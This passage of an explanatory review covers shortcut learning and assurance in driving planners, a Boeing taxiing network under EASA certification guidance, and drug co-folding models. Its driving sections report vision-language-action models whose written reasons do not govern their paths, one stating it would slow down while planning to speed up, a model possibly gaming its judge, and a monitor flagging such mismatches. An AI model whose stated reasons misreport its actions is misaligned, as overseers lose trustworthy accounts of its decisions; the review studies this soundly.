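| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

A team that chose the planner whose planned path was closest to the driver's would have picked Ego-MLP, which can't detect pedestrians. Ego-MLP scored so well partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing at the same speed is usually right in those cases.

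The halved speed is weaker evidence of a fault than the blank cameras, because any planner that uses speed sensibly would plan a shorter path at a lower speed. With no view of the road, VAD's paths moved only 9 centimetres further from the driver's on average. The cameras did help VAD, since its collision rate rose by more than half without them, but the distance measure barely reflected this. On the road-edge measure, which Li and colleagues added, UniAD clearly beats Ego-MLP.

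Open-loop results still give some information about closed-loop driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared models' rankings on questions about recorded scenes with their rankings when driving. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.66 for the most basic visual skills and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different designs. An open-loop score may therefore help a team judge whether more training data improved its planner, but it is a poor basis for choosing between planners with different designs.

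Closed-loop tests can also contain shortcuts. Bench2Drive, the standard benchmark, sends a simulated car along 220 routes. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites earlier evidence that planners given a target point on the route ahead learn to steer towards it as a shortcut. When one planner's design looks better than another's, part of the difference can therefore come from how well it uses the target point.

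### Driving models that give reasons

Newer systems add a language model. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, usually with the car's speed, recent motion and route. They write a reason, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and output a path. Developers hope engineers can use the reason to check the decision, but this works only if the reason comes from the images and the path depends on the reason.

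Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested the first requirement in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They gave 12 vision-language models clear images, images with one of 15 faults such as fog or a failed camera, and completely black images. On three-option questions about what nearby objects were doing, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with clear images.

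Some answers could be guessed from the questions, which named the camera and the object's position in the picture. Those details can suggest which way a vehicle is heading. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which may have let in some that it could guess. Other models depended much more on the images. The largest Qwen2-VL model's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the images were black. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

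To test the second requirement, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveMind, a collection of about 50,000 driving scenes. It keeps the images, the written reasoning and the car's own data (speed, past motion and route) separate, so researchers can train a model with any of them missing. The table shows scores at three seconds for versions of one model; higher scores are better.

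| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car's data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and car's data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Car's data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model with no images and no reasoning did as well as the full one, even in the closed-loop test. The other traffic in that test did not react to the car, and the test lasted only a few seconds, so a planner without images had little time to make errors. The low scores in the last row are weaker evidence, because a model without the route has no way to determine which way to turn.

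Song and colleagues also changed a trained model's inputs by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. They kept the images the same. The planned turn switched sides, but in every case they inspected, the model's written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

### Editing the stated reason

NVIDIA has tried to make a driving model's actions match its stated reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training data in which each reason links one driving decision to evidence visible at that moment. Some earlier datasets had labelled whole video clips, so a reason could refer to something that happened after the decision. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to favour paths that matched the stated reason. It reports that this improved consistency between reasons and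 actions by 37%. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that output only a path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent independent test and covers four driving models. The researchers kept the images fixed, rewrote the model's reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let the model plan again. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

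Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model trained with reinforcement learning, responded most consistently to changes in meaning. These edits moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, and the edit with the largest effect shifted the end of the path by about 2 metres on average. Another model, AutoVLA, responded more to whether the text was present than to what it meant. On one set of scenes, rewriting its decision moved the path 8% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved it 19% as far.

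Yet AutoVLA's unedited reasons matched its paths much better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. When AutoVLA's reasons described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. AutoVLA's words and path may agree because both are based on the same images and car data, without the words affecting the path. If so, an engineer could use the words to predict the path but not to find out what caused it.

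The result for Alpamayo-1.5 probably exaggerates the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by examining 150 of the model's outputs by hand. They rejected 50 of the reasons, mostly because the images didn't support them. In 26 of the other 100, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

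Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch was a useful warning. Yu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that compares each path with the lanes on a map and flags disagreements while the car is driving. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms, and it can't catch an unsafe path that matches its reason. The researchers chose the 150 outputs for variety, so the rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

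### Training the path to follow the words

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a model called Pinocchio to check each link in a driving model's output, from the scene to the description, justification, decision and path. They then rewarded a driving model when Pinocchio rated the links consistent. On about 20,000 German scenes, every link held in 61.4% of outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for matching the driver's path. The average distance from the driver's path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

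The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only five (7.6%). The model rewarded only for its path did so in three. In one scene with a cyclist, that model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. After a crash, an engineer who read only the text might look for a fault in the brakes instead of in the model's planning.

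Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, changed the training data instead. In ordinary recordings, each scene has one decision and one path, so a planner can learn the path from the scene and ignore the decision. They gave each scene several decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate), each with its own path. They made the extra paths by following the driver's route at different speeds, and excluded any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. Because the scene stays the same, the planner has to use the decision to choose the path. Switching the brake light by hand separates the light from the brake in much the same way.

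In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, Commit2Drive's path contradicted its stated decision 1.8% of the time, while the path of an earlier model, MindDrive, did so in the vast majority of frames. Commit2Drive's training encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it, and the decisions cover speed, not steering. Although the car usually followed its decisions, it didn't drive well, completing 56% of the routes in time. A decision that matches the path can also rest on the wrong cue. Where engineers know the right cue, such as a red light, they can have a fixed rule issue the decision, and the same planner will carry it out without retraining.

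## Learned components in aircraft: a taxiing network and the certification rules

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway as it taxis. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. The network doesn't learn by copying a pilot, so it avoids the causal confusion of cars trained on recorded driving, but its estimates can still depend on something other than the runway markings.

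### Searching a simulator for failures

Boeing required TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing aircraft, to keep the plane within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected the network to the flight simulator X-Plane to find conditions in which the plane would stray further. Boeing gave the university researchers on the team the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance which conditions the images might not cover.

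Each test specified six values: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway completely 9.1% of the time. The researchers scored each run by how close it came to the limit or how far it exceeded it, and plotted the scores against each condition. Almost all late-morning runs passed, but TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses it and obscures its markings.

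The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Bright light was not the cause of the 2 pm result, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

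They checked this by switching off shadows in the simulator, which nobody could do at a real airport. They kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed, varied the time of day, and ran the tests once with shadows and once without. The large swings in afternoon performance disappeared when shadows were off. An engineer who had tested TaxiNet only around midday or on cloudy afternoons would have missed the fault.

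To check whether the controller had contributed to the failures, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every run now met the requirement, so all the failures came from the network.

### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues then used the simulator to make new training sets of the same size as the original.

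| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied conditions made performance consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud, but didn't fix the errors at the crossing. The last version was trained with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway. It rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there, and elsewhere it did worse than the other retrained versions. The problem at the crossing may come from the camera as much as from the training, since the markings are hard to see there.

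Another attempted repair made the network worse. The researchers took the version that passed 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. Its pass rate fell to 73% when the extra images all showed the crossing, but rose to 85% when they showed varied conditions. A developer who fixes one failure therefore has to repeat the whole search for failures, not just the test that exposed it.

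The researchers used the same six conditions for retraining and testing, so the 86% doesn't cover other conditions, such as snow or a dirty lens. They describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype never meant for deployment, and say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Proving limits on a vision network

A simulator search can find failures but can't prove that none remain. Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. This is difficult with a camera because it requires a mathematical description of every image that could reach the network.

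In 2022 researchers replaced TaxiNet's camera with an image generator, which produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two random numbers that stand for all other variation. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a function with only four inputs. To make the analysis feasible, the researchers also shrank the images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones (from 216,000 numbers to 128) and replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The joined network is still a test problem for verification software in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

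The generator's two random numbers have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting a proof covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. This generator reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than the older one.

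They ran their full verification on an emergency braking system, not on taxiing. Their procedure divides the possible starting states into small regions and first looks for a failing run in each. If it finds none, it calculates limits on the images the network could receive, then on the braking command, then on the next state, and so on. It marks a region safe only if no state that could follow is unsafe. With greyscale images and an older generator, the procedure classified every region as safe or unsafe, whereas the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. With colour images and the new generator, it classified more than 80%.

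A proof of this kind would show that no change of light within the stated range could push the aircraft too far from the line, whatever features the network relies on. But it applies to the real system only to the extent that the generated images match real ones. If the generated images never include the aircraft's shadow, for example, the proof doesn't cover conditions in which the camera sees one.

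### Looking inside a landing network

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, examined more directly what a network relies on. Their network locates four points on a runway in an image taken during the approach, and the landing system uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

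The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers broke these descriptions down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. Their images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, which differ in colour and haze. They classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and as style if it did not. The network's last step, which turns the patches into runway points, gave almost all its weight to content patterns.

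This is encouraging, but a pattern can be the same in all four sources without being part of the runway. If every collection showed an access road beside the runway, the road would count as content. X-ray networks kept using some of their shortcuts at new hospitals for the same reason. Moving the runway within an image without changing its surroundings would be a stronger test.

### Why conventional certification doesn't carry over

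Engineers who write aircraft software start with requirements for the whole aircraft and break them down into requirements for each system and program. They then trace each line of code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can find the reason for any line and the code and tests that cover any requirement. Testing is only one part of this process. Valentin and colleagues note that the software standard DO-178C recognises that tests alone can't show the absence of errors.

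TaxiNet's handwritten controller could go through this process, but its network could not. Boeing trained a network because nobody can write down how the aircraft's position follows from 216,000 pixel values. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error over the whole training set, so no single weight has its own requirement. Engineers can still trace the code that multiplies the weights, but that code would run just as correctly if the weights made the network respond to the shadow.

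### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap, with checks on the data, the training and the finished model. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). The guidance is not yet binding. EASA will not accept a model that keeps learning in service, and at first it will not accept machine learning in components at the two most critical safety levels.

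The applicant first defines the operational design domain, which lists the conditions the component must handle and a range for each. For TaxiNet, this would include the six simulator values and camera effects such as blur from vibration. It should also include the position of the aircraft's shadow. Conditions like this can be overlooked, so EASA asks specialists to review the list for completeness.

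According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA also wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes to check. With six types of cloud and ten ranges for each of TaxiNet's other five values, there would be 600,000 boxes. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy rain from a clear sky, but the 4,000 simulator runs could have covered only a percent or two of the rest.

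Next, the applicant sets requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, labelling and how well it represents the domain. The applicant must also look for unwanted bias and remove it. In safety-related uses, the test data must share no examples with the training data and should ideally be real. In EASA's example of a visual landing system, separate groups created the two sets, and the developers had no access to the test set. At this stage, a reviewer of TaxiNet could ask whether any of the training images showed sunny afternoons.

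Before training, the applicant records the design of the model, the error measure and the performance it must reach. The applicant must also put a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in training. One such limit in EASA's guidance, which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*, is:

gap < √[(*d* · log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the complexity of the type of model. If *d* is 10,000, *N* is one million and *δ* is 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. With either method, the limit holds only if conditions in service match those in the data.

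After training, the applicant tests the model against each requirement. The tests cover small disturbances such as sensor noise, adverse conditions such as fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's demands, because no finite test set covers every possible input. EASA considers formal verification promising but still limited to small parts of the input range.

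Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, sometimes with less precise numbers to save memory. This can change its output, so the applicant has to verify the converted model too. In service, the system must monitor whether its inputs remain within the domain and its outputs and confidence remain acceptable. It must also record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If the domain included sunny afternoons, a monitor that checked only the time and the weather would have let TaxiNet continue on one.

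### What EASA asks about reasons

Most of these steps concern how well a model performs and in which conditions. EASA addresses a model's reasons mainly under explainability. It wants engineers, authorities and investigators to have explanations that strengthen the link between input and output, reveal remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. In the landing example, the developers used heat maps to check whether the network was taking shortcuts by relying on markings found only on some runways or on objects beside the runways.

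But the guidance asks applicants only to identify and document methods that meet these needs. It sets no result that the model must achieve, and EASA calls its list of methods illustrative because research is still under way. If an applicant can't open the "black box" far enough, EASA may require an extra layer of protection instead. A developer therefore has to check whether the model is right for the wrong reasons, but the guidance doesn't specify how much reliance on a shortcut would make the model fail.

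The tests for disturbances could provide stronger evidence than a heat map about what the network bases its position estimate on. If engineers move the shadow while keeping the aircraft still, the estimate should not change. EASA's wording would allow this test, but an applicant would have to choose to include shadows.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

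In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to more autonomous systems (Level 3) and reinforcement learning. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the industry standard that would provide many of the technical details was still a draft in October, with publication planned for the end of the year.

In September, EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It describes transparency as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The questions it suggests about model verification cover performance, generalisation and robustness, and an applicant could answer them all without showing which part of an image determined the output.

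### An assurance case for TaxiNet

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence is missing and which claims depend on it.

For TaxiNet, the main claim might be that the system can safely steer a particular type of aircraft along a named runway in daylight while the pilots monitor it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) identifies the main hazard in a similar taxiing system as straying too far from the centreline, which could take the aircraft off the side of the runway. Possible causes include a controller fault and markings that the camera can't see. The sketch below applies Fremont and colleagues' results to such a case.

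| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller works when the estimates are right | Runs using the true position | Passed, but the effect of small errors is untested |
| The estimates are accurate enough in all stated conditions | Simulator search and real images | Failed in simulation: the best version broke the limit in 14% of runs |
| The estimates depend on the runway markings | Tests that change the markings, shadows and surroundings separately | Original version failed with shadows; retrained versions were steady all day |
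| The aircraft's computer runs the model correctly | Repeat tests on that computer | Not tested |
| The pilots can take over in time | Tests of warnings and pilots' reactions | Not tested |

The second claim is false, so the case fails. Boeing could narrow the main claim by requiring the pilots to steer at the crossing, but it would then need evidence that they would take over before the aircraft gets there. It would also have to repeat the simulator search for the remaining conditions.

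The third claim matters because nobody can test every combination of conditions. If the estimates follow the markings and ignore everything else, good results in tested conditions are a better guide to untested ones. Adding a tyre mark to the runway had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, which is some evidence for the claim. Steady performance throughout the day is also encouraging, but repeating the shadow test on the retrained network would check the claim more directly.

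### Road vehicles

Car makers have comparable standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI and covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in service. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around an assurance case, which it calls a safety case. It lists topics the developer must address but sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark for driving performance. A developer could use either standard to argue that a car's braking network responds to pedestrians and not to the crossings where they usually appear. The developer would still have to design a test that separates the two, such as placing a pedestrian on a road with no crossing.

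## Drug-design models tested against the physics of binding

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. All amino acids have a similar backbone, but their side chains can be large or small, charged or oily. The folded protein often has a hollow in its surface called the binding pocket, and a ligand is a smaller molecule that fits into it.

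Physical forces determine whether the ligand stays in the protein's pocket. Opposite charges attract, oily groups tend to cluster away from water, and two atoms can't occupy the same space. To improve a ligand, chemists need to know its pose, meaning its position and shape in the pocket. They can measure the pose with X-rays if the protein and ligand form a crystal, but predicting it is faster.

Docking is the traditional way to predict how a ligand, such as a drug molecule, binds to a protein. *TEMPL* describes it as searching for possible poses and ranking them with a scoring function. Docking needs a structure of the protein to start from. Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 need only the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand's chemistry, and they predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. Their developers train them on the Protein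 Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions on average. For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) compares scores on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark. Without information about the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right, while the best earlier neural network got 38%. With the pocket specified, AlphaFold 3 got 93% right and the docking program AutoDock Vina got about 60%.

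AlphaFold 3 could have reached these scores by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recognising the protein's family and putting the ligand where similar ligands sit in the training structures.

### Rebuilding the pocket

To tell these apart, Masters and colleagues altered the pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit, then checked whether the models moved the ligand. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models: RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

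Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps to control cell division, with ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids have side chains within 3.5 Å of ATP. In one version the researchers changed all eleven to glycine, which has almost no side chain, and so removed the positive charges that hold ATP in place. In another they changed them to phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily side chains should fill the pocket. In the last they replaced each amino acid with a dissimilar one, using a standard measure of distance:

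*d* = √[(Δ*p*/*σ*ₚ)² + (Δ*v*/*σ*ᵥ)²]

Here Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume between the two amino acids, and each *σ* is the standard deviation of those differences. For example, the substitution of large, oily tryptophan for small, charged aspartate had a distance of 4.88.

The researchers also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket.

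| CDK2 pocket | Where the four models put ATP | Simulated chance that ATP stays bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | In the measured pose, to within 0.2–2.2 Å | 61% |
| All glycine | In nearly the same pose | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Fully inside the pocket (two models) or shifted but still close to it (two models) | 0% |
| All dissimilar | In the original pocket | 0% |

In several of the predictions for the last two pockets, atoms overlapped in ways that are physically impossible.

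All four developers had trained their models on the structure of CDK2 with ATP. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a structure that none of the models had trained on, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the models predicted the pose well in the unaltered pocket and gave almost the same pose after every change to the pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even in the unaltered pocket.

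Finally, they ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a common test set, altering each pocket in the same three ways. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same pose. Trusting only confident predictions would not have avoided the problem. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% of ligands were still in the measured pose after the change, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

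### How far the test supports the conclusion

Masters and colleagues conclude that the models don't follow the physics of binding. But nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence that the ligands would leave comes from chemical reasoning and, for CDK2 and one other protein, from the simulations. Researchers also ask whether models that predict orbits and weather follow the physics of what they predict.

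Those simulations weaken the glycine pocket's value as evidence against the models. ATP stayed bound 42% of the time, not far below the 61% for the natural pocket, because it could still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. A model that leaves ATP there may be right. The phenylalanine and dissimilar pockets are much better evidence, since ATP never stayed in either.

The simulations also change the interpretation of another of the paper's tests, in which the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first methyl group, which the researchers describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, ordinary glucose stayed bound 91% of the time, glucose with one methyl group 81%, and glucose with two only 6%. AlphaFold 3 left the glucose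 in place at first and then moved it out gradually, which is closer to the simulated result.

The models' training makes it harder to interpret a wrong prediction. The archive records ligands that bound to a protein and contains almost no examples of ones that failed to bind. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* notes that users, too, typically give co-folding models a known binder. The model must place the ligand somewhere, even if the ligand wouldn't bind at all and no position is correct. Its output is best read as a prediction of where the ligand would be if it did bind, and the original pocket may be a reasonable prediction.

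This defence doesn't explain the high confidence scores or the overlapping atoms, which are wrong whatever question the model is answering. Masters and colleagues suggest a cause for the model's insensitivity. Before making a prediction, a co-folding model usually receives related protein sequences, and sometimes related structures, from a database search. Changing eleven amino acids out of about 300 probably leaves the search results the same, so much of the model's input doesn't change. The insensitivity may therefore come from how developers prepare the input as well as from what the network has learned. In either case, a chemist gets a predicted pose that barely depends on the atoms around the ligand.

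The altered proteins might not fold properly. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that researchers could change up to 40% of a protein's amino acids, on average, before AlphaFold 3 predicted a meaningfully different fold. If a real protein with such changes unfolded, it would have no binding pocket.

### Mutations that laboratories have measured

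Natural mutations allow a fairer test because their effects are known. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with the measured structures of mutant proteins. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, had limited success predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, and did worst on the single mutations that deform it most.

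Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds, and here the results are better. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) compares its predictions with published laboratory measurements of cancer drugs against mutant forms of kinases, the enzyme family that includes CDK2 and MEK1. The predicted changes in the drugs' potency correlated with the measured ones at 0.72 but were too small. One mutation in ABL1, a leukaemia-related enzyme, raises the concentration of dasatinib needed to block the enzyme about 2,100-fold, whereas Boltz-2 predicted a 63-fold increase. For ponatinib, which still works against this mutant, the measured increase was 5-fold and the predicted one 3-fold.

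So some changes in the pocket do shift Boltz-2's output in the right direction. But *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Boltz-2's predictions barely changed when researchers mutated the binding site or altered the pose. The kinase mutations are also among the most studied in cancer medicine. Boltz-2's training data include a large public collection of binding measurements, so it may have learned some of these results, or similar ones, during training.

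### Resemblance to the training structures

If the models reproduce remembered poses, their accuracy should fall as new complexes become less like those in the archive. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested this on 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the last date covered by the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth model, Protenix. They measured each complex's resemblance to a training structure as:

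similarity = share of the pocket that matches × overlap between the ligand poses

If 90% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 60%, the similarity is 54 out of 100. Each complex's score is its similarity to the closest match in the training data. For all four models, accuracy fell steadily as this score fell.

The unfamiliar complexes were no harder in physical terms. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by docking each ligand back into the measured shape of its own protein, and docking did about equally well at every level of similarity. Even for unfamiliar complexes, the co-folding models usually found the right pocket, and most of their errors were in how the ligand sat inside it.

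The researchers also tested a method that involved hardly any prediction. They copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training structure and fitted the new ligand to it, adjusting it slightly to avoid collisions. On familiar complexes, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when they judged only the ligand's position. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports a similar result from a contest to predict poses in a coronavirus protein, where several co-folding entries scored above 80% and a baseline built from known ligands reached about 70%.

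This affects how to interpret the PoseBusters scores, because 87% of that benchmark's complexes have a similarity above 50 to something in the training data. Testing only on structures released after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this, since laboratories often publish new structures of proteins they have already studied. The effect resembles leakage between training and test data, even though no structure has to appear in both.

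So far, more training data has helped mainly by making more complexes familiar to the models. Boltz-2's training data cover almost two more years of the archive, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on complexes that were still unfamiliar. A version of Boltz-1 that uses some physics to steer atoms away from impossible positions produced far fewer collisions, but its accuracy still depended on similarity to the training data. A chemist who checks a pose only for overlapping atoms could therefore accept one that the model has wrongly carried over from another complex.

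### New ligands for a familiar protein

Much of the work in a drug project is modifying a ligand for one protein, and co-folding has done well in this setting. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. For the 489 structures clear enough to score, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each got about 70% of the poses right, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for the docking program DOCK3.7.

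AlphaFold 3 was no less accurate on ligands that differed from all the earlier Mac1 ligands. This need not contradict Škrinjar and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues measured only how much the ligands resembled each other chemically. The protein and pocket were the same throughout, and the public archives already held up to 326 of the group's Mac1 structures. Most of the new ligands also belonged to just four chemical families. The test shows that AlphaFold 3 can place a new ligand in a well-studied pocket, but not how well it would do in an unfamiliar one.

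AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly but got the protein around it wrong. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop beside the pocket had moved by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these. It predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which part of the protein's backbone had twisted. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model has learned typical patterns of contact rather than the underlying physics.

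Kim and colleagues then tried a different task, distinguishing molecules that bind from those that don't. In earlier projects, researchers had used docking to search hundreds of millions of molecules or more for each of three other proteins, then tested the most promising ones and some lower-ranked ones in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues scored the tested molecules again with each method.

| Protein | Molecules tested | Binders | AUROC, docking | AUROC, AlphaFold 3 confidence | AUROC, Boltz-2 potency |
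|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 0.71 | 0.46 | about 0.71 |

Docking beat AlphaFold 3 on all three proteins. It beat Boltz-2 on one, tied on another and lost on the third, while running about 10,000 times faster. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour docking because docking had selected most of the molecules. AlphaFold 3's poor results are unsurprising, since its confidence score estimates whether a pose is accurate, not whether the molecule binds. They are still a reason for caution about using the score to predict binding.

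Boltz-2's developers reported a clearer advantage over docking in *Boltz-2*, where the model's average precision on past laboratory screens was nearly double that of earlier methods. Similarity to the training data may again explain some of the difference. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 did best on proteins whose binders resembled compounds in its training data, and that it did worse than docking on AmpC.

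### Unfamiliar receptors

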